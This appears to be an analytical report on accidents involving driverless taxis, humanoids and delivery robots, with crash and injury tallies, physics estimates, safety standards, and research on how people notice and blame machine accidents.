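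Motorhead found five Tesla crashes that the AI did not directly cause, because a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the software had first failed harmlessly, leaving the car stopped or unable to continue, and the operator then hit something. Tesla nevertheless told NHTSA that its automated system was engaged in all five, so a count of AI accidents based only on that field of the reports would wrongly include them. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving.

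### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles. At the national rate for 2025, there would have been about three deaths over its 271 million miles. Even if there were no deaths, the 3/T rule would show only that Waymo's death rate was no higher than about the national average.

People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, though no Waymo is known to have started any of those crashes. The table also includes Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die after being hit by a self-driving car, which was a test vehicle rather than a taxi.

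| Date and place | What happened | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018, Tempe | An Uber test car with a safety driver hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road | Investigators blamed the distracted safety driver and criticised Uber; the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| January 2025, San Francisco | A speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car | The speeding driver |
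| September 2025, Tempe | A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo; another car then hit the rider and left | The motorcycle hit the Waymo from behind; the second driver fled |
| August 2026, Dallas | An SUV hit a man crossing at night and threw him 30 feet, where an empty Waymo also hit him | The SUV hit him first; whether the Waymo could have avoided him is unclear |

A more recent crash may belong on the list. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that an SUV ran into a stationary Waymo in Phoenix on 16 November 2026. The SUV's driver went to hospital in critical condition, and police suspected speeding.

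Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation to estimate how its cars would affect road deaths. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation contains only the dangers its designers put in.

The clearest severe AI accident involving a driverless taxi happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. An attentive human driver might also have hit her, but would be unlikely to have driven off with her underneath the car.

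### Failures that are not crashes

A driverless taxi can endanger people without touching anything. Federal crash reports leave out these failures, so what we know about them comes from schools, fire departments and videos.

School buses are the best-documented case, and they show that even a fix that reaches the whole fleet may not solve the problem. American drivers must stop when a bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district counted 20 illegal passes by Waymos between the start of the school year and 1 December 2025, and Atlanta's schools counted six. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November, yet Austin reported four more violations between the recall in December and mid-January. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after the fix.

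Human error caused one of these incidents. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant for advice. The assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off, and the car drove past. Waymo's assistants advise the car but do not steer it, so a bystander would have seen a robot break the law without seeing the human error behind it.

Driverless taxis may be obstructing emergency crews less often, even though the fleet has grown. San Francisco's fire chief cited at least 39 reports of interference by Waymo and Cruise cars in roughly the first half of 2023, or more than six a month. The department later reported 31 from April 2025 to June 2026, about two a month, when Waymo had far more cars in the city. Cruise's departure must explain part of the fall, and the department may have counted differently each time.

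Even a rare obstruction can be serious. In March 2026 a Waymo got stuck while making a U-turn in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Waymo also calls emergency services when passengers don't respond, usually because they are asleep. Austin recorded nearly 100 such calls in 2025, and only 3% led to someone going to hospital. These calls will probably increase with the number of rides unless Waymo finds a better way to wake people.

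Failures that stop many cars at once are the most likely to get worse as fleets grow. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled and blocked intersections, and the company suspended service. In 2026, it paused service in several southern cities because of flooding. It also paused service in San Francisco because of heavy rain on 18 November, after videos showed cars stopped on flooded streets.

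If a city's fleet doubles, a similar power cut could leave twice as many cars standing on the same streets. Each car that blocks a junction also traps others, so the delay could more than double. Remote help may also run short. In March 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is enough when cars need help at different times but not when a city's whole fleet needs it at once. Such a failure might keep an ambulance from reaching a patient without directly injuring anyone or adding to the crash rate.

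## Humanoid, household and delivery robots

For humanoids, household robots and delivery robots, even the number of machines is uncertain.

### How many there are, and where they work

Estimates of the number of humanoids that makers sold or shipped in 2025 range from 7,000 to 16,000. The lowest, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), covers industrial and professional machines but not consumer or military ones, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). It includes only full-size humanoids, taller than 140 cm, according to the IFR press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That excludes the Unitree G1, a popular Chinese model about 130 cm tall. Unitree (2026) says it alone shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Fortune (2026) cites a count of over 13,000 by the research firm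 Omdia, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the highest estimate.

Estimates for 2026 also disagree. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists global counts of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure of just over 38,000 for the first nine months. Added to Counterpoint's 16,000 for 2025, that makes about 54,000 humanoids in less than two years, 70% of them less than a year old.

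Forecasts are further apart. Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026, which would require another 12,000 in the last quarter. Bank of America forecasts 90,000, which would require another 52,000 in that quarter, more than three times the third-quarter figure. The bank forecasts 1.2 million shipments in 2030, while IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts about 510,000.

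Counterpoint Research (2026) also breaks down the first half of 2026 by use. The machine numbers below apply its percentages to 22,000 humanoids.

| Use | Share | Humanoids | Near the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 | Entertainers yes, the rest mostly no |
| Service and guidance | 19% | About 4,200 | Yes |
| Manufacturing | 13% | About 2,900 | No |
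| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | About 1,100 | No |

Counterpoint counts entertainment robots and laboratory machines together, so the share of humanoids working near the public could be from about a fifth to four-fifths. Susanne Bieller of the IFR told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions bought them or companies used them to generate training data. Carmakers were trying out between a few and a few dozen per plant. But the share working near the public is growing. 第一财经's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026) reports that humanoids serving people in parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third quarter's growth.

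The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37% from the year before. The count covers 238 suppliers and is not scaled up to the whole industry. Most of the robots were domestic machines for the mass market. Few were humanoids, though at least two companies have promised to deliver general-purpose robots to homes in 2026.

The IFR also counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, but this category includes machines that carry goods inside buildings. Pavement delivery robots number in the thousands. In late 2025, Starship had about 2,700, and its American competitor Serve Robotics had about 2,000.

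### How a robot injures someone

A robot vacuum cleaner that weighs 4 kg and moves at 0.3 m/s has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, too little to hurt anyone it bumps into, though people can still trip over it. A humanoid has much more energy even when standing still, because its height gives it potential energy that becomes kinetic energy if it falls.

Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, gives the G1's weight as roughly 70 pounds, or 32 kg. If its centre of mass is halfway up its 1.3 m height, a fall to the floor releases

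E = m × g × h = 32 × 9.8 × 0.65 ≈ 204 joules

A 1.3 m humanoid robot releases about 200 joules when it falls over, as much as a 5 kg bowling ball dropped from about 4 m. If it topples stiffly around its feet, the top of its head reaches the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 m/s, or 22 km/h. A person underneath would absorb only part of the energy, and a robot that bends its knees on the way down would land more gently. If a robot is scaled up in proportion, its weight grows with the cube of its height and its fall energy with the fourth power, so a 1.7 m version would weigh about 72 kg and release about 600 joules.

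When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the power goes off and brakes hold the joints in place. A humanoid robot collapses if its power goes off, because it stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. To stop safely, it has to kneel or sit down under control, which takes time and depends on motors and software that may have just failed. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that recent work addresses falls and hardware failures.

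Limbs are dangerous in a different way. Prada cites a torque of over 100 newton metres for the G1's joints. A motor that applies 100 newton metres while a leg turns through one radian (57 degrees) can give the leg up to 100 joules of energy. Cutting the motor's power does not remove that energy once the leg is moving. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) puts the G1's kick at 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. This comparison seems confused, since 100 newtons is about the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. The force of a kick depends on how fast the leg is moving and how quickly the victim's body stops it.

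Lim also writes that robots like the G1 can perform complex programmed movements but are poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. Close range is especially difficult because a toddler at the robot's feet may be below the camera's view or hidden behind the robot's arm, and a child can run a metre in half a second.

Learned control adds failures that engineers can't list beforehand. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of physical AI, give the example of a robot in a kitchen with a child. The robot could face too many situations for anyone to write down which movements are safe, and any list may have gaps its writers can't foresee. The same instruction can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another. A robot can also endanger a child without touching them, for example by handing them a knife. The three also point to evidence that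 models can recognise a risk in the abstract and still fail to act safely when they meet it.

### Why a cage doesn't work in a kitchen

Fencing off a kitchen robot would keep the family out of the kitchen, and sensors that stop a robot when someone comes near need more distance than most kitchens allow. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s, and the robot takes half a second to react and another half second to stop. The person covers 1.6 m in that time and the robot 0.75 m, so the robot has to start reacting when they are at least 2.35 m apart, which in a small kitchen would mean standing still whenever anyone came in.

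Many household robots also can't do their jobs at a distance from people. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them. Alt and colleagues argue that most physical work requires contact, whereas driverless cars stay safe mostly by not hitting things.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force, pressure and energy of contact between factory robots and people, supplementing the main industrial-robot standard, ISO 10218. The highest energy limit is under 3 joules. The falling G1 has about 70 times that much energy, so a humanoid can't meet such a limit just by moving its arms slowly. The limits were also set for adult workers, and a child's body tolerates less.

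Standards for robots outside factories are less developed. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, dates from 2014, before anyone controlled robots with foundation models. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must actively balance, but only for industrial use. In September 2026 the IFR still listed safety standards among the obstacles to wider use of humanoids. Alt and colleagues add that existing standards deal with harm from impact, so they don't cover hazards such as a knife near a toddler.

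### Known injuries from humanoids

In November 2025, a Unitree humanoid performing martial arts at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the robot's operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The operator was still in training, and the show had no barrier, no warning line and nobody watching the crowd. The family reached a settlement with the museum's operator, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The case became widely known only in August 2026.

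A less harmful kick became much better known. On 1 June 2026, a G1 in a clown wig was performing at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. He collapsed in pain but was not seriously hurt. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that his mother criticised the staff for reacting slowly. Prada's article mentions engineers who said the robot was working as intended. The AI Incident Database says the cause is not established and lists remote-control systems among those that may have been involved. Regardless of the cause, children were standing within reach and the robot did not stop before hitting one.

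The table adds four other reported injuries. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes one, and Malayil's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China* describes another. 中国新闻周刊 reports the Chengdu case, and Lim reports the Shanxi case. Where the reports don't give a cause, the last column is a judgment based on the circumstances.

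| Date and place | What happened | Outcome | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Xiangyang | Humanoid kicked a girl at a museum | Four teeth lost, three stitches | Remote control; crowd management |
| December 2025, China | G1 that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer | Pain | Remote control; the engineer stood within reach |
| February 2026, Chengdu | A 1.6 m humanoid left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator | Bruising | Programming or perception; crowd management |
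| March 2026, Shanxi | G1 swung its arm in a dance and hit a child | Injury of unreported severity | Perception; probably crowd management |
| Early 2026, place not reported | G1 lost its balance during a show | Injured nose | Balance control; probably crowd management |
| June 2026, Urumqi | G1 kicked a boy | Pain, no serious injury | Crowd management; perception; programming or remote control unclear |

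Five of the six injuries happened at shows, and a barrier would probably have prevented most of them. Few look like AI accidents. The most likely are the Chengdu and balance cases, because trained software often controls walking and balance. The OECD monitor attributes the engineer's injury to a malfunction, but a robot that accurately copies a person's kick is working as designed.

Videos alone are poor evidence of robot accidents. In August 2026 Sina News reported that a viral clip of a Unitree robot "losing control" and hitting people in China was an advertising stunt. An Indonesian marketing team admitted to staging it.

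### Delivery robots

A delivery robot can't fall far, but a 40 kg one moving at 6 km/h has about 56 joules of kinetic energy and would hit a person at shin height. It can knock over someone who is unsteady or block a wheelchair user who has no way around it.

In September 2024 a Starship robot knocked a university employee to the ground in Arizona, presumably because its perception failed. A year later a Serve robot and a man on a mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood after the robot moved into his path and stopped. It may have detected him but wrongly predicted his path. In January 2026 a train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot stuck on the tracks, but nobody was hurt. In October 2026 a robot and a bus collided in Tallinn. Whether the robot misread a traffic light or an operator sent it across is unclear from public reports.

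In Tallinn, the bus's braking injured its passengers, so a small robot in traffic can cause worse injuries than one would expect from its weight and speed.

### Would one cooked cat end the industry?

Stuart Russell wrote in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 essay in Scientific American, that if one badly designed home robot cooks the cat, "the domestic robot industry will be out of business". He argued that makers can foresee this and so have strong economic reasons to build robots that understand what people value. This was one of his reasons for thinking that the safety problem could be solved.

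Nothing like that has followed the kicks. Makers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, just after the Urumqi video spread, compared with an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year. Unitree had listed on the Shanghai stock exchange by August, and its share price was briefly the third-highest on China's domestic market, according to November headlines on 第一财经.

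This doesn't refute Russell, because the Urumqi injury was mild, performing robots aren't domestic robots, and people could blame the staff. The 2023 accident in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian is a harder test. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis at the end of 2024. Waymo kept growing, which suggests that an accident, especially one handled badly, can put a company out of business without stopping its industry.

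Robot makers have more reason to be careful if an accident ruins only the company responsible than if it reduces sales across the industry. Suppose an accident would cost the humanoid industry 1 billion yuan in lost sales, spread according to market share. Leju Robotics, which had 2.9% of shipments in the first half of 2026, would lose 29 million yuan, and its competitors would lose the rest. A maker of that size would save money by skipping a 50-million-yuan precaution, even one certain to prevent the accident. The law could change this by making the responsible company pay for the harm.

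Alt and colleagues have other reasons to doubt that the market will enforce safety. Employers have previously adopted machines that severely harmed many workers until regulation caught up. Safety can also make a robot less useful. On one benchmark, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but substantially worse at their tasks.

A robot may hurt someone other than its buyer. Huang Nan, who manages operations at an amusement park, told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who can afford a humanoid can go into the business. One leading maker's model cost 99,000 yuan (about $14,000) in 2025, and some newer ones cost less than a tenth of that. Huang's park assigns a safety officer to each show and clears people away before large movements, but Huang said such measures depend entirely on self-discipline because the industry has no common standard. A venue can save money by skipping them, which puts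 its audience at risk.

### Frequent failures and rare ones

The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new American nonprofit, accepts part of Russell's argument. Its paper *The Case for Physical AI Safety* notes that robots running on foundation models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests, and the institute expects them to do worse in real homes. At a 90% success rate, a robot that did 20 tasks a day would fail twice a day on average. The institute thinks buyers won't accept this, so makers will have to fix frequent failures to sell anything. It worries instead about robots that do very well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use.

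Buyers can't discipline makers over rare failures, as an example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates. If a million home robots each do 20 tasks a day, they do 7.3 billion tasks a year. If one task in 100 million seriously injures someone, there are 73 serious injuries a year. But a single household would expect one only every 13,700 years, so neither the owner's experience nor a few hundred reviews would reveal the danger. Even a million test tasks without an injury would show only, by the 3/T rule, that the rate was below 3 per million, which is 300 times the true rate in this example.

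So far, the known injuries don't fit this account well. Most came from an obvious hazard, a robot kicking or dancing beside a crowd, and none is known to involve a general-purpose robot that had passed extensive safety tests. The institute may also be too confident that buyers will reject unreliable robots. The IFR says most current humanoid applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator. A maker can therefore sell a robot whose software fails often, as long as an operator can take over, but the operator's mistakes then add to the risk.

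### What can be said about accident rates

Without data on how many hours humanoids performed, the five injuries at shows are compatible with very different accident rates. If 5,000 humanoids performed for 50 hours each between November 2025 and June 2026, there were 20 known injuries per million hours. If 15,000 performed for 500 hours each, there were about 0.7 per million hours. The nine-month delay in Xiangyang suggests that some injuries never reached the news, which would make the true rate higher in both cases.

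A trend is even harder to see, because if the long-run average were five injuries for a period of that length, the count would usually fall between two and nine by chance alone. Cameras are also common at shows but rare in factories and homes, so the list is weak evidence about which setting is most dangerous.

The number of injuries will probably rise. Counterpoint's figures show robot shipments rising nearly fourfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, with most of the recent growth in machines that meet the public. If the hours these robots work near people grow as fast, the injury rate per hour would have to fall by about three-quarters a year to keep the number of injuries from rising. That could happen at shows, where ropes, trained operators and a ban on kicks near children cost little. But a family can't rope off a household robot that has to move around the kitchen to load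 the dishwasher.

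## What makes an accident salient

The third premise, that people will notice robot accidents, requires more than brief, heavy news coverage. An accident could get that coverage, yet people could forget it within days and worry no more than before. Salience has three parts, news coverage, memory and worry, and researchers measure each differently.

| Part | Typical measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
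| Noticing | News reports, web searches, the share of people who have heard of an event | News reports show what editors published, not what readers took in |
| Remembering | Asking people weeks later to name accidents without a prompt | Needs repeated surveys |
| Ranking | Asking people to rate a risk or place it among others | The answer depends on which other risks are on the list |

In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. According to *Robots are the future, and we don't trust them* (Maxwell, 2018), people on social media quickly joked that the robot takeover had begun. They had noticed the accident, but the jokes suggest it didn't make them much more worried about robots.

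### How people judge risks

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people judged most of them more common as the first, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In another experiment, people heard lists containing 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 people thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

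A robot injury that someone filmed comes to mind easily, as a famous name does. The clown wig and the video may explain why the kick in Urumqi became better known than the more harmful one in Xiangyang. Crashes by human drivers also come to mind easily, since most people know someone who has had one, but few crashes involving strangers stand out. A harmful chatbot answer usually leaves only text on one person's screen. People may therefore underestimate how often chatbots do harm and overestimate how often robots do.

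Availability affects how common people think a hazard is, but people can also fear a hazard they know to be rare. From the 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether victims had chosen to run the risk. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. These were unfamiliarity and dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. Dread in particular predicted how risky people thought a hazard was, whereas experts' ratings followed yearly deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, experts ranked nuclear power twentieth for risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it first, although they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year.

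A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi never agreed to the risk, and the technology is new. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people rated identical traffic situations as more novel when a machine was driving. But robots have so far hurt only one or two people at a time, so they lack the catastrophic potential that made nuclear power frightening. Ordinary driving scores low on both dread and unfamiliarity because drivers feel in control and are used to it. Chatbots are also unfamiliar, but their users choose to use them and can stop, which should limit dread unless the user is a child.

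Slovic also helped to develop a third account, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues published in 1988 as the social amplification of risk. In this account, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends strengthen or weaken the signals from an accident as they pass them on. The results can include lost sales, new rules and suspicion of related technologies. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. The public response depends most on what the accident seems to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may change little because people understand trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that worse is coming. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but severely damaged the American nuclear industry.

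*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a case of amplification that didn't involve a robot. An informal blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a study. A lawsuit or a parliamentary hearing can also draw attention to a harmful chatbot answer, as a video does to a kick. Institutions can also make an accident less salient, as the museum operator's settlement with the family in Xiangyang may have done. Police and insurers handle most human drivers' crashes as routine, which keeps those crashes from looking like signs of a wider problem.

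### Robots compared with software

If Slovic is right, people should find robots more worrying than software that does similar work, because it is easy to picture a robot hurting someone. The best-known evidence is *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), a report by the polling company Ipsos MORI for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In two weekend workshops and two evening focus groups, participants discussed uses of machine learning and placed them on a chart of social risk against social value. They rated self-driving cars the riskiest. They generally rated uses that involved a physical machine as riskier than "virtual" ones such as tailored marketing, because they worried most about physical harm.

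Medical diagnosis was an exception. A wrong diagnosis can kill, but participants rated the risk as low because they expected doctors to check the results. They had also seen a striking example of success. Rodriguez, in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, quotes the researcher Julia Powles, who pointed out that the organisers had illustrated diagnosis with a 2011 Stanford study of breast cancer, and that similar accuracy was unproven more generally. The ranking may therefore reflect the choice of examples as much as concern about physical harm.

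This finding came from the discussion groups, not from a survey, as news reports said. Ipsos MORI also interviewed 978 people across the UK, who split evenly on whether the benefits of machine learning outweigh its risks. The work also predates modern chatbots, so nobody in the discussion groups compared a household robot with a chatbot that gives advice to a suicidal teenager.

A newer study compares humanoids with other robots instead of with software. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak showed 76 people in the US and UK AI-generated pictures of robots helping older people with eight tasks. For each task, 36 of them rated how safe they felt with a humanoid and with a special-purpose machine. They felt significantly safer with the special-purpose machine for five tasks, including vacuuming and laundry, and did not feel safer with the humanoid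 for any. They were still fairly comfortable with humanoids, except for one carrying a person upstairs, which they feared might trip or run out of battery.

These ratings are probably too favorable to both kinds of robot, because Radka and colleagues told participants to assume that the machines were extensively tested and approved by regulators, and no one read about an accident. When the researchers asked a panel of six people with disabilities, all six said they would not want a humanoid to help them.

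People might blame a robot more for an accident if it has a humanlike body. In an experiment described in PLOS's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), participants blamed AI systems more for real-world wrongs when they saw the systems as having more humanlike minds. A face and two legs could encourage that impression, though the experiment was about minds rather than bodies.

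### Press coverage per crash

In 2018 Elon Musk complained that a Tesla crash resulting in a broken ankle was front-page news, while the roughly 40,000 people who died on American roads in a year got almost no coverage (quoted in Jalopnik's *The Problem Isn't Media Coverage Of Semi-Autonomous Car Crashes*). *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) predicted outsized coverage of driverless crashes, and Franklin and colleagues write that it already exists. None of the three counted articles. Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser analysed reporting on autonomous driving in five leading German newspapers and found it not very detailed. The title of their paper, *Undifferentiated optimism and scandalized accidents*, suggests that driverless cars also get favourable coverage.

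The closest thing to a measure of salience is the number of reports per incident in the AI Incident Database. Between July 2014 and February 2025, the database collected 565 reports on 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, or about 7.5 per incident. By October 2025, it held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents of all kinds, or about 4.2 per incident when those involving autonomous vehicles are excluded. Autonomous vehicle incidents therefore received nearly 80% more reports each, which fits the idea that physical accidents draw attention.

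But the database leaves out crashes that got no coverage. Even if all 565 articles from the decade had been about the 537 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in 2024, that would be only about one article per crash. Most driverless crashes evidently get little or no press, while a few get a great deal. The database also misses articles that nobody submits, so the true figures are higher.

There seems to be no equivalent count for ordinary cars. Local news outlets run short items on many fatal crashes, so Musk's "almost no coverage" is more accurate for national front pages than for the press as a whole. A proper comparison would match crashes by severity and place, and count local and national reports separately.

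### Whether people judge machines more harshly

An accident can also stand out because people think it is worse. Experimenters test this by describing the same harm to different groups and changing only who caused it.

People usually judge a machine that acts alone more harshly than they judge a person. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave trial judges an invented case in which glare from a mirrored building led a taxi to hit a jaywalker who was glancing at her phone. The judges put 52% of the fault on the taxi if it drove itself and 43% if a person drove it, although they had read that self-driving cars crash about as often as human drivers. The difference affected whether the pedestrian would be paid, because a pedestrian who is mostly at fault recovers nothing. She would have recovered something from 67% of the judges in the self-driving case and 51% in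 the human one. The judges also showed bias between human drivers. They put 47% of the fault on a driver called Bonnie and 39% on one called Brad, and Bonnie's result was statistically indistinguishable from the self-driving taxi's.

Franklin and colleagues likewise found that people blamed machines more than humans for the same driving mistakes. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that people judged human drivers' choices in accident dilemmas as more morally permissible than the same choices by autonomous vehicles. One suggested reason is that people can imagine being the driver and having a split second to decide.

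When a person and a machine share control, people often put more of the blame on the person. Awad and Levine (2020) described cars in which a human and a machine shared the driving, with one driving and the other watching and able to step in. When both failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants blamed the human more than the machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't specify which member was at fault. People held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people held an active AI driving assistant less responsible for a crash than the driver it was helping.

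The table gives the sizes of these effects. The statistic d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The values for the judges and for Franklin and colleagues were calculated from published test statistics.

| Study | Participants | Who got more blame | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachlinski and Wistrich, fault | 518 judges | Machine driving alone | 9 percentage points, d ≈ 0.37 |
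| Franklin and colleagues, two experiments | 198 and 317 | Machine driving alone | d ≈ 0.3 |
| Awad and Levine, first experiment | 786 | Human sharing control | 17 points out of 100 |
| Awad and Levine, national US sample | 2,000 | Human sharing control | 2.6 points out of 100 |
| Nyilasy and colleagues, four experiments | 1,801 | Human teamed with an AI | 7 to 14 points out of 100, d = 0.24 to 0.71 |
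| *Intelligence brings responsibility* | Not stated | Human with an active AI assistant | d = 1.19 |

These results are compatible because the judges compared one crash with another, whereas Awad and Levine's participants divided the blame within a single crash. They gave the machine 75.6 points of blame out of 100 when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human supervised it, and 48.5 when it supervised a human. People can therefore blame a machine more than a human who drives alone, but less than a human who shares control of the car with it.

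Blame also depends on who made the mistake. When only one of the two drivers erred, Awad and Levine's participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham found a similar pattern in *Who's to Blame?*, in which 628 people judged cases from driving, medicine and war and tended to blame the agent that broke a norm.

When a human and an AI both err, people may blame the human because they see the AI as less free to act. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and that this accounted for the shift in responsibility. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites several studies in which people blamed machines more when the machines seemed more autonomous. The shift toward blaming humans can be unfair. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are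 blamed for crashes* (2022) that drivers of partly automated cars get blamed even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

This matters for the fourth premise, that people will blame accidents on AI. While robots have safety drivers and remote operators, much of the blame will probably go to those people, as it did after Elaine Herzberg's death and after the kick in Xiangyang. Blame should shift towards the machine as those people disappear. But people who blame the machine may really be blaming its maker, and they could be furious with a taxi company without thinking any worse of AI. Awad and Levine's participants gave similar ratings to the car and to the company behind it. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people put little blame on the users of fully autonomous vehicles and a lot on manufacturers and government.

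Driverless cars may attract blame even when other drivers hit them. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* reports that after such crashes, people focus on the occupant's lack of control and imagine what might have happened if the occupant had been in control. If so, the public could blame Waymo for some of the many rear-end collisions in its record.

Some evidence suggests that the same injury seems worse when a machine causes it, though blame is not the same as salience. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments in which participants judged a crash as more severe and less acceptable if automation caused it, whether the victim was injured or killed. In a second experiment by Rachlinski and Wistrich, judges set damages for pain and suffering after a taxi hit someone in a crosswalk. The average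 award was $330,000 if the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 if a person was driving. But the median was $100,000 in both cases, so the typical award was the same, and a few very large awards pulled up the averages.

The kind of mistake affected blame more than the kind of driver did. In Franklin and colleagues' second experiment, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones, across both kinds of driver. People could therefore blame robots heavily, since robots often fail at things people find easy, such as noticing a toddler. All these experiments used written scenarios, though, and a video of such an accident might provoke a much stronger reaction.

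### When accidents become familiar

The main objection to the third premise is that people get used to familiar harms. About 100 people die on American roads every day, and hardly anyone outside their families and towns hears their names. If robots become as ordinary as cars, each robot accident may get less attention as the number of accidents grows.

How much this matters depends on how fast interest fades. Suppose the first accident of some kind gets one unit of attention and the nth accident gets

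attention = n^(−a)

where a higher a means that interest fades faster. When a is 1, for instance, the tenth accident gets a tenth as much attention as the first.

| a | 10th accident | 100th accident | First 100 accidents together | First 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fading) | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 18.6 | 61.8 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

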